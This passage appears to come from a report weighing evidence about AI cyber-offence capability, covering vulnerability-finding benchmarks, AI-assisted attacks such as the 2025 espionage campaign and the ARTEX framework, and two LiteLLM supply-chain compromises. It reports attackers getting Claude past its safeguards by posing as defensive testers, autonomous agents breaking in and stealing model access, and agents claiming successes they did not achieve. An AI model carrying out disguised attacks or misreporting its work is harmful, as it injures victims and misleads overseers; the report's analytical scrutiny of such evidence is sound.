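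*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of the startup AISLE, reports a test in which small, cheap models were given the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with a list price starting at $25 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder for them. One model worked out the full chain of reasoning, another worked out part of it, and one labeled the code safe.

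AISLE gave the models the relevant function and described its context, so they skipped a large part of the job, which is finding one bad function among an operating system's hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledges this and says that the experiments do not show small models discovering and exploiting such a flaw by themselves. When AISLE asked how to fit a large attack into the small space that the FreeBSD flaw allows, none of the models came up with Mythos Preview's solution of splitting it across 15 requests. Some suggested other routes, which AISLE did not test. AISLE also sells a system for finding flaws that uses many different models, so it gains if customers believe the choice of model matters little. None of this makes its results wrong, and it published the transcripts. The results support the narrower claim that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws once they are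 pointed to the right place.

The other well-known piece of evidence comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) how someone with access to Mythos scanned the code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Epoch counts the other four as false positives, while Stenberg counts three false positives and one ordinary bug that was not a security problem. He saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better than earlier tools.

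curl is a poor place to look for such a difference, though. It is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the preceding 8 to 10 months. If only one or two findable flaws remain, a brilliant tool and a mediocre one will return nearly the same result. Stenberg also notes that the first tools had easier bugs to find. The curl scan counts against the idea that Mythos finds serious flaws wherever it looks, but it cannot rank Mythos against the tools that went before it. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview is very capable at discovery, that earlier models were too, and that its advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

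A claimed gain is more believable when the budget is fixed, the test set-up stays the same, the tasks are newer than the training data, the false positive rate is low, the results come from people with no stake in them, and people accept and pay for the work. Each of these conditions rules out one way for scores to improve without a gain in ability.

### A fixed budget

AI models do better when they have more time, tokens or attempts, so a score can rise because the tester allowed more of them. AISI avoided this when it compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones by allowing both models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. This gap is smaller than the one on ExploitGym, but a higher token limit cannot explain it.

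The number of attempts matters as much as their length. Some tests count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in *k* tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of passing is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on one try in ten would score 10% with one attempt, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. AISI reports averages over single attempts, Anthropic's smart-contract test allows eight, and OpenAI allows sixteen on its internal cyber ranges. Scores under different rules are not comparable without adjustment.

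Models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. Mythos Preview costs $25 or more per million tokens, over 200 times as much as the cheapest model in AISLE's experiment. Fort argues that a defender might do better to run cheap models over everything than to run an expensive one in a few places. Equal token limits are a reasonable basis for comparing models' skill, but equal spending is a better basis for judging what an attacker or defender can achieve with $10,000.

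### The same test set-up

A model takes a test through software, called a harness, that determines which tools it can use and what it can remember from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player must work out by experimenting, shows how much the harness can matter. Under the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Under a second set-up, it can also keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories, using features that its developer offers to customers.

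ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Mowshowitz (2026) gives scores of 70.3% and 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run with similar features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

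| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Tested in the same set-up, two models released about two months apart differ by 55 to 62 points, which is still a very large gain. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% makes it look like 92 points, but those scores come from different set-ups. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* table lists both in a single column. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The harness features helped a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol had similar ones in OpenAI's run and reached only 38.3%, so most of the difference has to come from the models.

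The standard set-up is better for comparing developers, while the other is closer to what a paying customer gets. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts general-purpose features that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and cost, but he rejects software written specially to beat the test. Only the standard set-up still separates GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, because scores on the other have reached their ceiling.

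### Tasks newer than the training data

Models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions or answers, the test may measure memory rather than ability. This is called contamination, and it is a particular problem for hacking benchmarks because security researchers publish detailed accounts of old flaws and how to exploit them.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only between June and August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra still beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin on the new set and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised because nobody had reported them.

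GPT-6 Astra did not repeat its perfect score on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench. It achieved arbitrary code execution in 31.5% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%, according to the Albanian news report *Testet e pavarura*. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and the scoring may differ. Most likely, the 100% score overstated how reliably the model could attack an unfamiliar flaw, and the improvement on its predecessor was real. Results on ExploitGym fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% there and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

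Anthropic took the same precaution with its smart-contract test, in which a model tries to steal simulated money from financial programs that run on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues used only 12 contracts, all of which real thieves had attacked after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Using only new tasks protects against memorisation, but such tasks are scarce, so samples are often small, and one or two contracts that hold a lot of money can greatly change the dollar total.

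### The false positive rate

A false positive is a report of a flaw that is not there. Counting only correct reports rewards a tool that flags everything. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw, and a tool catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the sound ones. It produces about 110 reports, and about 100 of them are wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the wrong reports to about 10, so about half the reports are now correct. That is a large improvement for the people who must check each report, even though the tool finds no more flaws than before.

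Two days after AISLE published its experiment, a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after being shown the repaired code. AISLE then tested six models three times each on both the old and the repaired code. All 18 runs on the old code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. Only one model was right every time. Fort added the result to the article and argued that the system around the model has to catch such errors.

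Mythos Preview seems to do better on false positives. Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, told Vicens that the model helps experienced staff reduce them, and Epoch suggests that this is because it can write exploits. If an exploit works, the flaw is real. The curl result looks more mixed. Four of the five "confirmed" security flaws weren't security flaws, but the same report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those. A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of finding it covers.

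### Results from people with no stake

A developer chooses which results to publish and can stop testing when the numbers look good. Outsiders are less likely to do either, although few are entirely independent. Mozilla, Cloudflare, Amazon and Palo Alto Networks all praised Mythos Preview, but they received early access and free credits as partners in Project Glasswing. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. One reason to take that assessment seriously is that it includes a result showing almost no progress. On evasion tasks, Irregular measured 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

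People with nothing to sell can also be wrong about a tool they use every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial METR ran in 2025, in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

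That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to current models. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI cut task time by about 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, although both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to. The gap in the first trial between the programmers' impressions and their measured times is still a reason to prefer measurements to testimonials, including testimonials that AI is useless.

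### Work that people accept and pay for

Benchmark tasks usually have a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. In paid work, the client's instructions may be vague, the files have to open, and a result that is 90% right may be worth nothing. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to capture these difficulties in the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design, video and data analysis, that professionals had already completed for money. Human judges then decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's.

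When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months on such work is hard to dismiss as skill at taking exams. The best agent still falls short of the professional on more than half the projects, and the index measures whether judges find the work acceptable, not whether anyone has bought it.

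For software flaws, the nearest equivalent to a satisfied client is a maintainer who accepts the report and fixes the program. AISLE judges itself by this standard and counts over 180 flaws that outsiders have validated. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says AISLE's system found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. This is better evidence for AISLE's case than the experiment on isolated code, because the system had to find the flaws itself, but it doesn't show how much searching that took.

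Sales figures are a weaker sign of a real gain in ability than acceptance is. A company may buy an AI system because its competitors have one, and a capable model may go unused for months while lawyers and security staff decide whether to allow it.

### Dismissing a real gain

Some reactions to Mythos Preview understated the gain rather than hyping it. The Decoder reported AISLE's experiment and a similar one under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although neither experiment ruled out that Mythos was better at building working exploits. That ability was half of Anthropic's claim, and the half for which Epoch later found the strongest evidence. Others pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, apparently an equal model, without any wave of disastrous attacks. But GPT-5.5 equaled only the early version of Mythos Preview, and a month without such attacks doesn't measure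 ability alone, because what criminals do with a model also depends on safeguards and on how fast they adopt new tools.

Some of the criticism was justified. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Vicens that the model was "a real technical advance" but that what was known about its use in the field did not support the alarm among policymakers. Both judgements can be true, because the first is about the model's ability and the second is about its likely effects.

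An announcement that sounds like marketing is weak evidence for or against a real gain in ability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is a leap, and that a company would announce a leap 90% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there wasn't. The announcement should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 60%. If the model instead passed a test that it would pass 80% of the time if it were a leap and 10% of the time otherwise, the estimate should rise from 50% to 89%. These figures are invented, but as long as companies are at least as likely to boast when there is a leap as when there isn't, a boast is never a reason to lower the estimate.

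Dismissing a real gain as hype can lead to harm that would have been easy to prevent. Stenberg thought the excitement over Mythos was mostly marketing, but wrote in the same post that AI tools in general are far better at finding security flaws than the older kind. Stenberg warned that any project that has not yet used them will probably find a huge number of flaws when it does, and that attackers can run the same tools.

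## What recorded AI-assisted attacks show

Unlike tests of what a model can do, records of real attacks show what people have done with one. To use them as evidence of AI risk, we need to know both whether the attackers used AI and whether it made a difference. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a scam email has used AI, but the email might have fooled just as many people with the mistakes left in. AI made a difference if the attack would otherwise have failed, taken longer or reached fewer victims.

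Public reports of such attacks draw on five kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can prove.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers' own logs, seized or left exposed | Which tasks they gave to the AI | Work they did elsewhere, or whether the AI's reports of success were true |
| Decoy systems, which exist only to record intruders | What attackers try, and when they start | Whether the same attack worked on anyone real |
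| An AI provider's records of its customers | What the attackers asked that provider's model to do | What happened on the victims' networks, or what the attackers did with other models |
| A victim's report | What the attackers took or broke | Usually, whether they used AI |
| An official attribution | Whom a government or security company holds responsible | How much the AI helped, and often the evidence behind the claim |

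None of the five can show by itself whether the attack would have succeeded without AI.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The law firm Paul Weiss's summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, says the group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic said Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The security company ZeroFox counts four successful intrusions, so the campaign failed against most of its targets.

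Anthropic was well placed to describe what the group had asked Claude to do. But outsiders can't inspect the conversations, and security researchers objected that the report lacked the technical detail needed to check it.

The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. Suppose an operation consists of 90 routine searches and 10 decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. A model that did only the searches would have done 90% of the tasks, though an ordinary scanning program might have done many of them too. Anthropic also could not tell from its records how many of the 30 organisations the group would have attacked with human staff alone.

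The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, considers the campaign significant but unusual. Its *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) presents the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 as more typical. In that breach, one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and directed every stage of the intrusion. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator had a live attack running 40 minutes later. There is a fairly strong case that AI mattered here, because one person would normally need colleagues or much more time to examine so many servers.

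Missing detail is a bigger problem when a company warns about attacks that have not happened. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning". Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports Martin's objection that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work, survive or escape the police. The 2025 report also had gaps, but it described an event, while Amodei's warning was speculative.

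### Unknown flaws

In May 2026 Google reported that a crime group had used AI to find a zero-day. Tests had already shown that models could find such flaws, and this case documented criminals using them to do it. A single case does not show how common this is, and it is compatible with CSIS's view that AI is not producing zero-day attacks "at scale". Criminals were also using zero-days long before they had AI, so the group might have found or bought one anyway.

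A feared wave of attacks that never appears in the record is also hard to interpret. Suppose researchers announce a serious flaw in software that most websites run, and many people expect attackers with AI to exploit it before site owners install the fix. A week later, nobody has reported mass exploitation. The warning may have been exaggerated, because AI sped up attackers less than people feared. It may instead look exaggerated because it worked, and enough owners installed the fix to leave few sites open to attack. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, since intruders don't always use their access at once. We can't tell from the absence of reports which of these explanations is right.

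### ARTEX

The largest body of evidence concerns ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which a company lets testers attack its network to find weak points. ARTEX connects to a separate AI model chosen by the user and directs a team of AI agents towards a goal the user writes in ordinary language. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, reports that criminals and other attackers had been using the program since at least August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies remain in circulation.

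The attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were cheap and had no visible safeguards. They did not need the much stronger models that solved Zero Energy.

In the best-documented case, thieves attacked South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about some 67,000 people. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026), researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found the attackers' instructions to the AI, session histories and settings in folders that the attackers had left open to the public. The case therefore has both a measured harm and good evidence that the thieves used AI, but the logs don't show whether they would have got in without it.

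Amazon's evidence came from decoys that recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. Some agents searched for access to commercial AI models that they could steal, and the attackers used the stolen access to run more searches. Amazon could see what the agents did on its decoys but could not verify the successes they claimed elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). An agent's claim of success is weak evidence, because models sometimes report work that they have not done.

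Microsoft has named six groups that use ARTEX. Its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says they used it to "accelerate their existing workflows". One of them, a financially motivated group, began targeting the financial sector with it in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). If Microsoft is right about the six, ARTEX has mainly helped people who were already breaking into networks work faster.

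### How attempted sign-ins became break-ins

The most quoted number about ARTEX comes from an attack on ConnectWise, which sells software to the IT firms that smaller businesses hire. One of its products, Cloud Backup, copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, so it has standing permission to enter each customer's tenant, which is an organisation's separate area within the service. In October 2026 attackers used a stolen credential belonging to Cloud Backup to enter those tenants.

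Reports differ on whether the attackers accessed more than 2,250 organisations or only tried to. The figure comes from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October. Microsoft wrote that the attackers had used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). On 21 October, the trade news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" those tenants. Microsoft edited its post five days later, so the two outlets may have seen different versions.

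In its alert on 13 November, the FBI wrote that the compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. It cited the same source for this figure and for its statement that some intrusions took less than three hours. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, traces the three-hour figure to Microsoft, so the FBI almost certainly took the number of tenants from Microsoft too and changed the verb. Four days later it changed the verb back, in a statement that Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) quotes as describing "attempted authentication against" the same number of tenants.

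By then the stronger claim was spreading. Voice of America's *ФБР попереджає глобальні кібератаки з використанням ШІ* reported in Ukrainian that hackers had gained access to the accounts of more than 2,250 clients. Infosecurity Magazine had written in October that the group "attempted" to sign in, but its November article on the alert repeated the FBI's phrase. IBTimes UK explained that the number refers to attempts, not confirmed breaches.

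The FBI's phrase had some basis, because the stolen credential worked in every tenant that had authorised Cloud Backup. But iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) describes a separate wave of attempts on 16 tenants, in fields such as national security and trade, that failed because most of them did not use ConnectWise.

Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) includes counts made by Huntress, a company that watches smaller businesses' systems for intruders. The table lists them beside Microsoft's.

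| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Tenants that the attackers tried to enter, according to Microsoft |
| Nearly 1,000 | Tenants where Huntress found sign-in attempts from the attackers' internet address |
| More than 300 | Tenants among those where a sign-in succeeded |
| At least 162 | Tenants where Huntress had confirmed unauthorised access by 16 October |
| Unknown | Tenants from which the attackers took data |

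The third number also changed meaning when it was reported. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies' secrets at risk* reported that hackers had "compromised" over 300 organisations. This is a smaller change, since signing in with a stolen credential is an intrusion. But Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that anyone read or copied customer data. ConnectWise cannot see into its customers' tenants, so it could not tell whether anyone had, and each customer had to investigate for itself.

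Microsoft paired the 2,250 tenants with a speed of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but that speed comes from an earlier stage of the campaign, which Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes separately. It was the peak rate on 11 October, when the attackers made more than 151,000 password guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations, all of which failed. With the stolen credentials, they made just over 200 sign-ins in nearly four minutes, or more than 50 a minute. At 2,900 a minute, one attempt on each of the 2,250 tenants would have taken 47 seconds, but Huntress recorded the main sweep as lasting more than two hours.

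The number of ARTEX installations is also uncertain. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 computers with an exposed ARTEX control page. It found common attack tools on only 155 of them, though TechRadar called all of them "malicious instances". The rest may include computers run by legitimate testers and by criminals who keep their tools elsewhere. The true number of installations is probably higher than 1,465, because the control page does not normally need to be public.

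The attribution rests mostly on Microsoft, which assessed that a group aligned with the Chinese state was responsible. ConnectWise agreed, but it said that its evidence included intelligence from Microsoft, so its agreement adds little independent support. The FBI's alert named no government, according to Soha. Microsoft may well be right, since it runs the service that the attackers entered and can see far more of it than anyone else.

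### Has AI helped unskilled criminals?

A study of cybercrime forums from 2022 to 2025 found that AI gave little help to unskilled criminals. CSIS suggests this is because AI-written code often contained serious errors that beginners could not recognise. Two families of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, had the same encryption flaws because their makers had relied on templates from the same AI tool. CSIS thinks AI most helps mid-level groups, which have enough skill to check its work but too few people to operate on a large scale.

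The study ended before the tools that now worry investigators appeared. In May, the FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned of a rented kit, first seen in April, that gives "less-technical attackers" AI features for breaking into accounts. In November, the bureau wrote that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

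These warnings concern what the tools make possible. Overturning the study's finding would take evidence that unskilled people now succeed where they used to fail. The groups Microsoft names don't fit that description, and the one behind the ConnectWise attack has been active since 2021. However, large companies and governments investigate established groups more closely than amateurs, so beginners may be missing from the record even if they are active.

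There is also evidence that attackers still need technical skill. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker whose AI system found targets and weaknesses but could not get past the login barriers. The attacker then took over manually and stole data. In *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, the security firm Arete concluded from another campaign that AI adds efficiency but does not replace technical skill.

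The forum finding probably holds for the years it covers, but it is a poor guide to 2026. An agent that runs its own code can detect when it fails and try again, which removes part of the difficulty beginners used to face. This is a reason to expect attacks to become easier for beginners, though nobody has yet measured how much easier they have become. An uplift study could measure this by having beginners attack a practice network with and without a tool like ARTEX.

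### The missing denominator

To estimate the marginal risk from AI, an analyst would subtract the number of attacks that would have happened without it from the number that did happen. There are records only of attacks that happened, and investigators see only some of those. The analyst would also need the missing number to calculate a percentage increase, such as 20%, because the extra attacks have to be divided by it.

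CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, but that figure could rise without any increase in total attacks if more of the existing attackers started using AI. For example, if there were 1,000 attacks in each year, and groups using AI made 100 of them in 2024 and 189 in 2025, the increase would be 89%. According to CSIS, most of the attacks CrowdStrike counted used familiar methods.

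Incident counts can also understate the effect of AI. A fake email written by a chatbot may look exactly like one written by a person, so investigators may not record it as AI-assisted. If AI caused 300 extra attacks and investigators noticed its use in 50 of them, the count would miss the other 250.

Press coverage also distorts incident databases. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Kali365 kit in *FBI Warns of AI-Powered Kali365 Phishing Attacks Targeting Microsoft 365 Accounts* (2026). The stated reason is that a press article described the use of AI. If journalists wrote about AI more often, such a database would tend to grow even while crime stayed level. A single entry can also represent one victim or thousands.

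A high volume of attack activity is not by itself evidence of AI. In February 2025 researchers found a network of over 130,000 hijacked devices guessing passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts (Help Net Security, *Massive botnet hits Microsoft 365 accounts*, 2025). An FBI agent's affidavit records that a Chinese group's scanning system processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024 (CyberScoop, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*). Neither account attributes the volume to AI. The ConnectWise attackers made about 111,000 password guesses on their busiest day. Guesses and scanning tasks are different things, but the comparison shows that automation was already working at this scale.

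The ConnectWise attack had a close precedent. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency warned that attackers might have stolen credentials from Commvault, another company that backs up Microsoft 365 data, and used them to enter customers' systems. The Hacker News' *CISA Warns of Suspected Broader SaaS Attacks Exploiting App Secrets* (2025) mentions no AI. At ConnectWise, the attackers moved through tenants in a fixed order a few seconds apart, which Huntress took as a sign of a script working from a list. An ordinary script could have done this. Microsoft says that ARTEX accelerated the scanning, the password guessing and the abuse of the stolen credentials, but the password guessing failed, and nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got the credentials. AI probably saved them time, but the public evidence does not establish that the attack depended on it.

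A larger claim also lacks a baseline. CrowdStrike said that another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The group's earlier pace would be much more informative about AI's contribution than a longer list of victims. If the group had previously breached 10 targets in that time, AI may account for most of the 140, but if it had breached 120, AI may have added little.

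The speed of attacks may be easier to compare than their number. Companies that investigate break-ins can often work out when an attacker first touched a network and when the attacker gained control of it. If they published those times for all their cases, with and without signs of AI, there would be a baseline for the claim of under three hours. But the groups that adopt AI first may already be faster, so the fairest comparison would follow the same groups before and after they adopted it.

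## Attacks on the AI software supply chain

The ConnectWise attackers got into customers' accounts with a credential that belonged to a supplier those customers trusted. Companies that build or use AI also rely on many suppliers, and in 2026 attackers twice hijacked one of them, an open-source library called LiteLLM. A supply-chain attack harms users by tampering with a component, tool or dataset that they trust. The attacker doesn't need AI, but such attacks count as AI risks because AI systems hold valuable credentials and because training data gives attackers a target that ordinary software lacks.

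The chain starts with training data. Developers collect much of it from public websites and code repositories, so strangers control what it contains. Model files, which hold the trained parameters, come next. A developer controls the originals, but anyone can upload an altered copy to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and files in some formats can run hidden code when loaded. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, some of which may have been researchers' tests.

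Programs usually reach a model through libraries, packages of ready-made code maintained by volunteers or small companies. Build tools test and publish these libraries automatically, and often hold the credentials for publishing them. The supply chain ends with AI agents and their plug-ins. A plug-in's author controls its code, and the agent runs with whatever permissions its user has given it. In April 2026 the company OX Security warned that a widely used toolkit for connecting agents to plug-ins would run any command it received, and LiteLLM had to patch its own software as a result.

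### March: a stolen publishing token

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred AI models in the same way. Many companies route all their AI traffic through this gateway, so it often has access to the keys for every AI provider they use. GitGuardian (2026), a company that searches for leaked credentials, quotes a description of such a gateway as "a vault of other people's keys".

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. In late February an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's build set-up and took a privileged access token, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the replacements, according to Aqua's explanation in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages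 compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it fetched the malicious one. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, this copy stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python libraries. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The second version's code ran whenever Python started on a machine, even if no program there used LiteLLM, and sent passwords, cloud keys and AI keys to the attackers.

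The malware had a bug that made it keep starting new processes until machines ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after it disrupted his computer. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

### October: a key that still worked

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes signed container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) and a publishing account tied to a single office laptop. The company also adopted trusted publishing, in which the build system gets a short-lived pass for each release instead of storing a permanent token. In the week of the attack, however, it had temporarily widened release rights so that two engineers could send out daily fixes.

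The October attack started on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal service that the company used to run AI agents. The team deleted the file about three hours later but didn't revoke the key, so any copy of the key still worked. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack from that key to three stolen GitHub tokens and then to the malicious release.

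According to GitGuardian's summary, the attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, to obtain a GitHub token belonging to one of the organisation's owners, and then stole tokens from two more maintainers. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off a protection on the code and build a release from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The attacker used the second token to approve the release and the third to delete records of it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then signed and published the malware.

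The company first suspected that the attacker got in through a recently patched software flaw, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that suspicion on 22 October. The company corrected it the next day. The failure was a key that nobody had revoked, so someone who read only the first account might have wrongly concluded that faster patching was the remedy.

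### Counting the damage

There are at least three ways to measure the damage from an attack like this, and they give very different impressions of its size. Download counts measure how often computers fetched the malicious code. Exposed credentials are those the malware could read or copy. A confirmed intrusion requires evidence that somebody got into an organisation's systems.

| Measure | March | October |
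|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM, or 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Exposed credentials | Stolen files matched to over 2,000 organisations, most of them exposed through Trivy | No public count |
| Confirmed intrusions | A few across the whole campaign, with one publicly tied to LiteLLM | None publicly confirmed by 26 October |

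The two durations for March don't agree. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, a figure that most later coverage repeated. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The download counts offer a way to check. PyPI puts normal traffic at about 1,700 installs of LiteLLM a minute, so:

downloads = installs per minute × minutes × share of installs that take the newest version

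At normal traffic, 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes would mean that about 46% of installs took the newest version, which matches PyPI's estimate of 40–50%. The same number of downloads in 40 minutes would put that share at 175%, which is impossible unless traffic was far above normal. The 152-minute figure is therefore more likely to be right.

The October count comes from the security company Wiz, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Help Net Security cites an estimate of 23 million downloads a week. At that rate, 49,000 downloads in 104 minutes would be about a fifth of normal traffic. Users may have become more careful since March, but Wiz and PyPI may have counted differently. In both cases, one company's build system could account for hundreds of downloads, so there would be fewer victims than downloads.

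### Where the figure of 2,500 organisations came from

In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK said that the March attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, the automated sequences that test and publish software. According to SOCRadar, CloudSEK based these figures on stolen files and logs that analysts believed came from the campaign. The analysts looked in each file for signs of its owner, such as the name of the server that ran the build or the email domain of the programmer whose change started it, then grouped the files by organisation.

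CloudSEK called the result "reconstructed exposure" and warned, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, that the figures don't prove that every listed organisation was compromised or that every credential was stolen. Even if a file shows whose computer the malware ran on, it can't show whether anyone later used the passwords in it.

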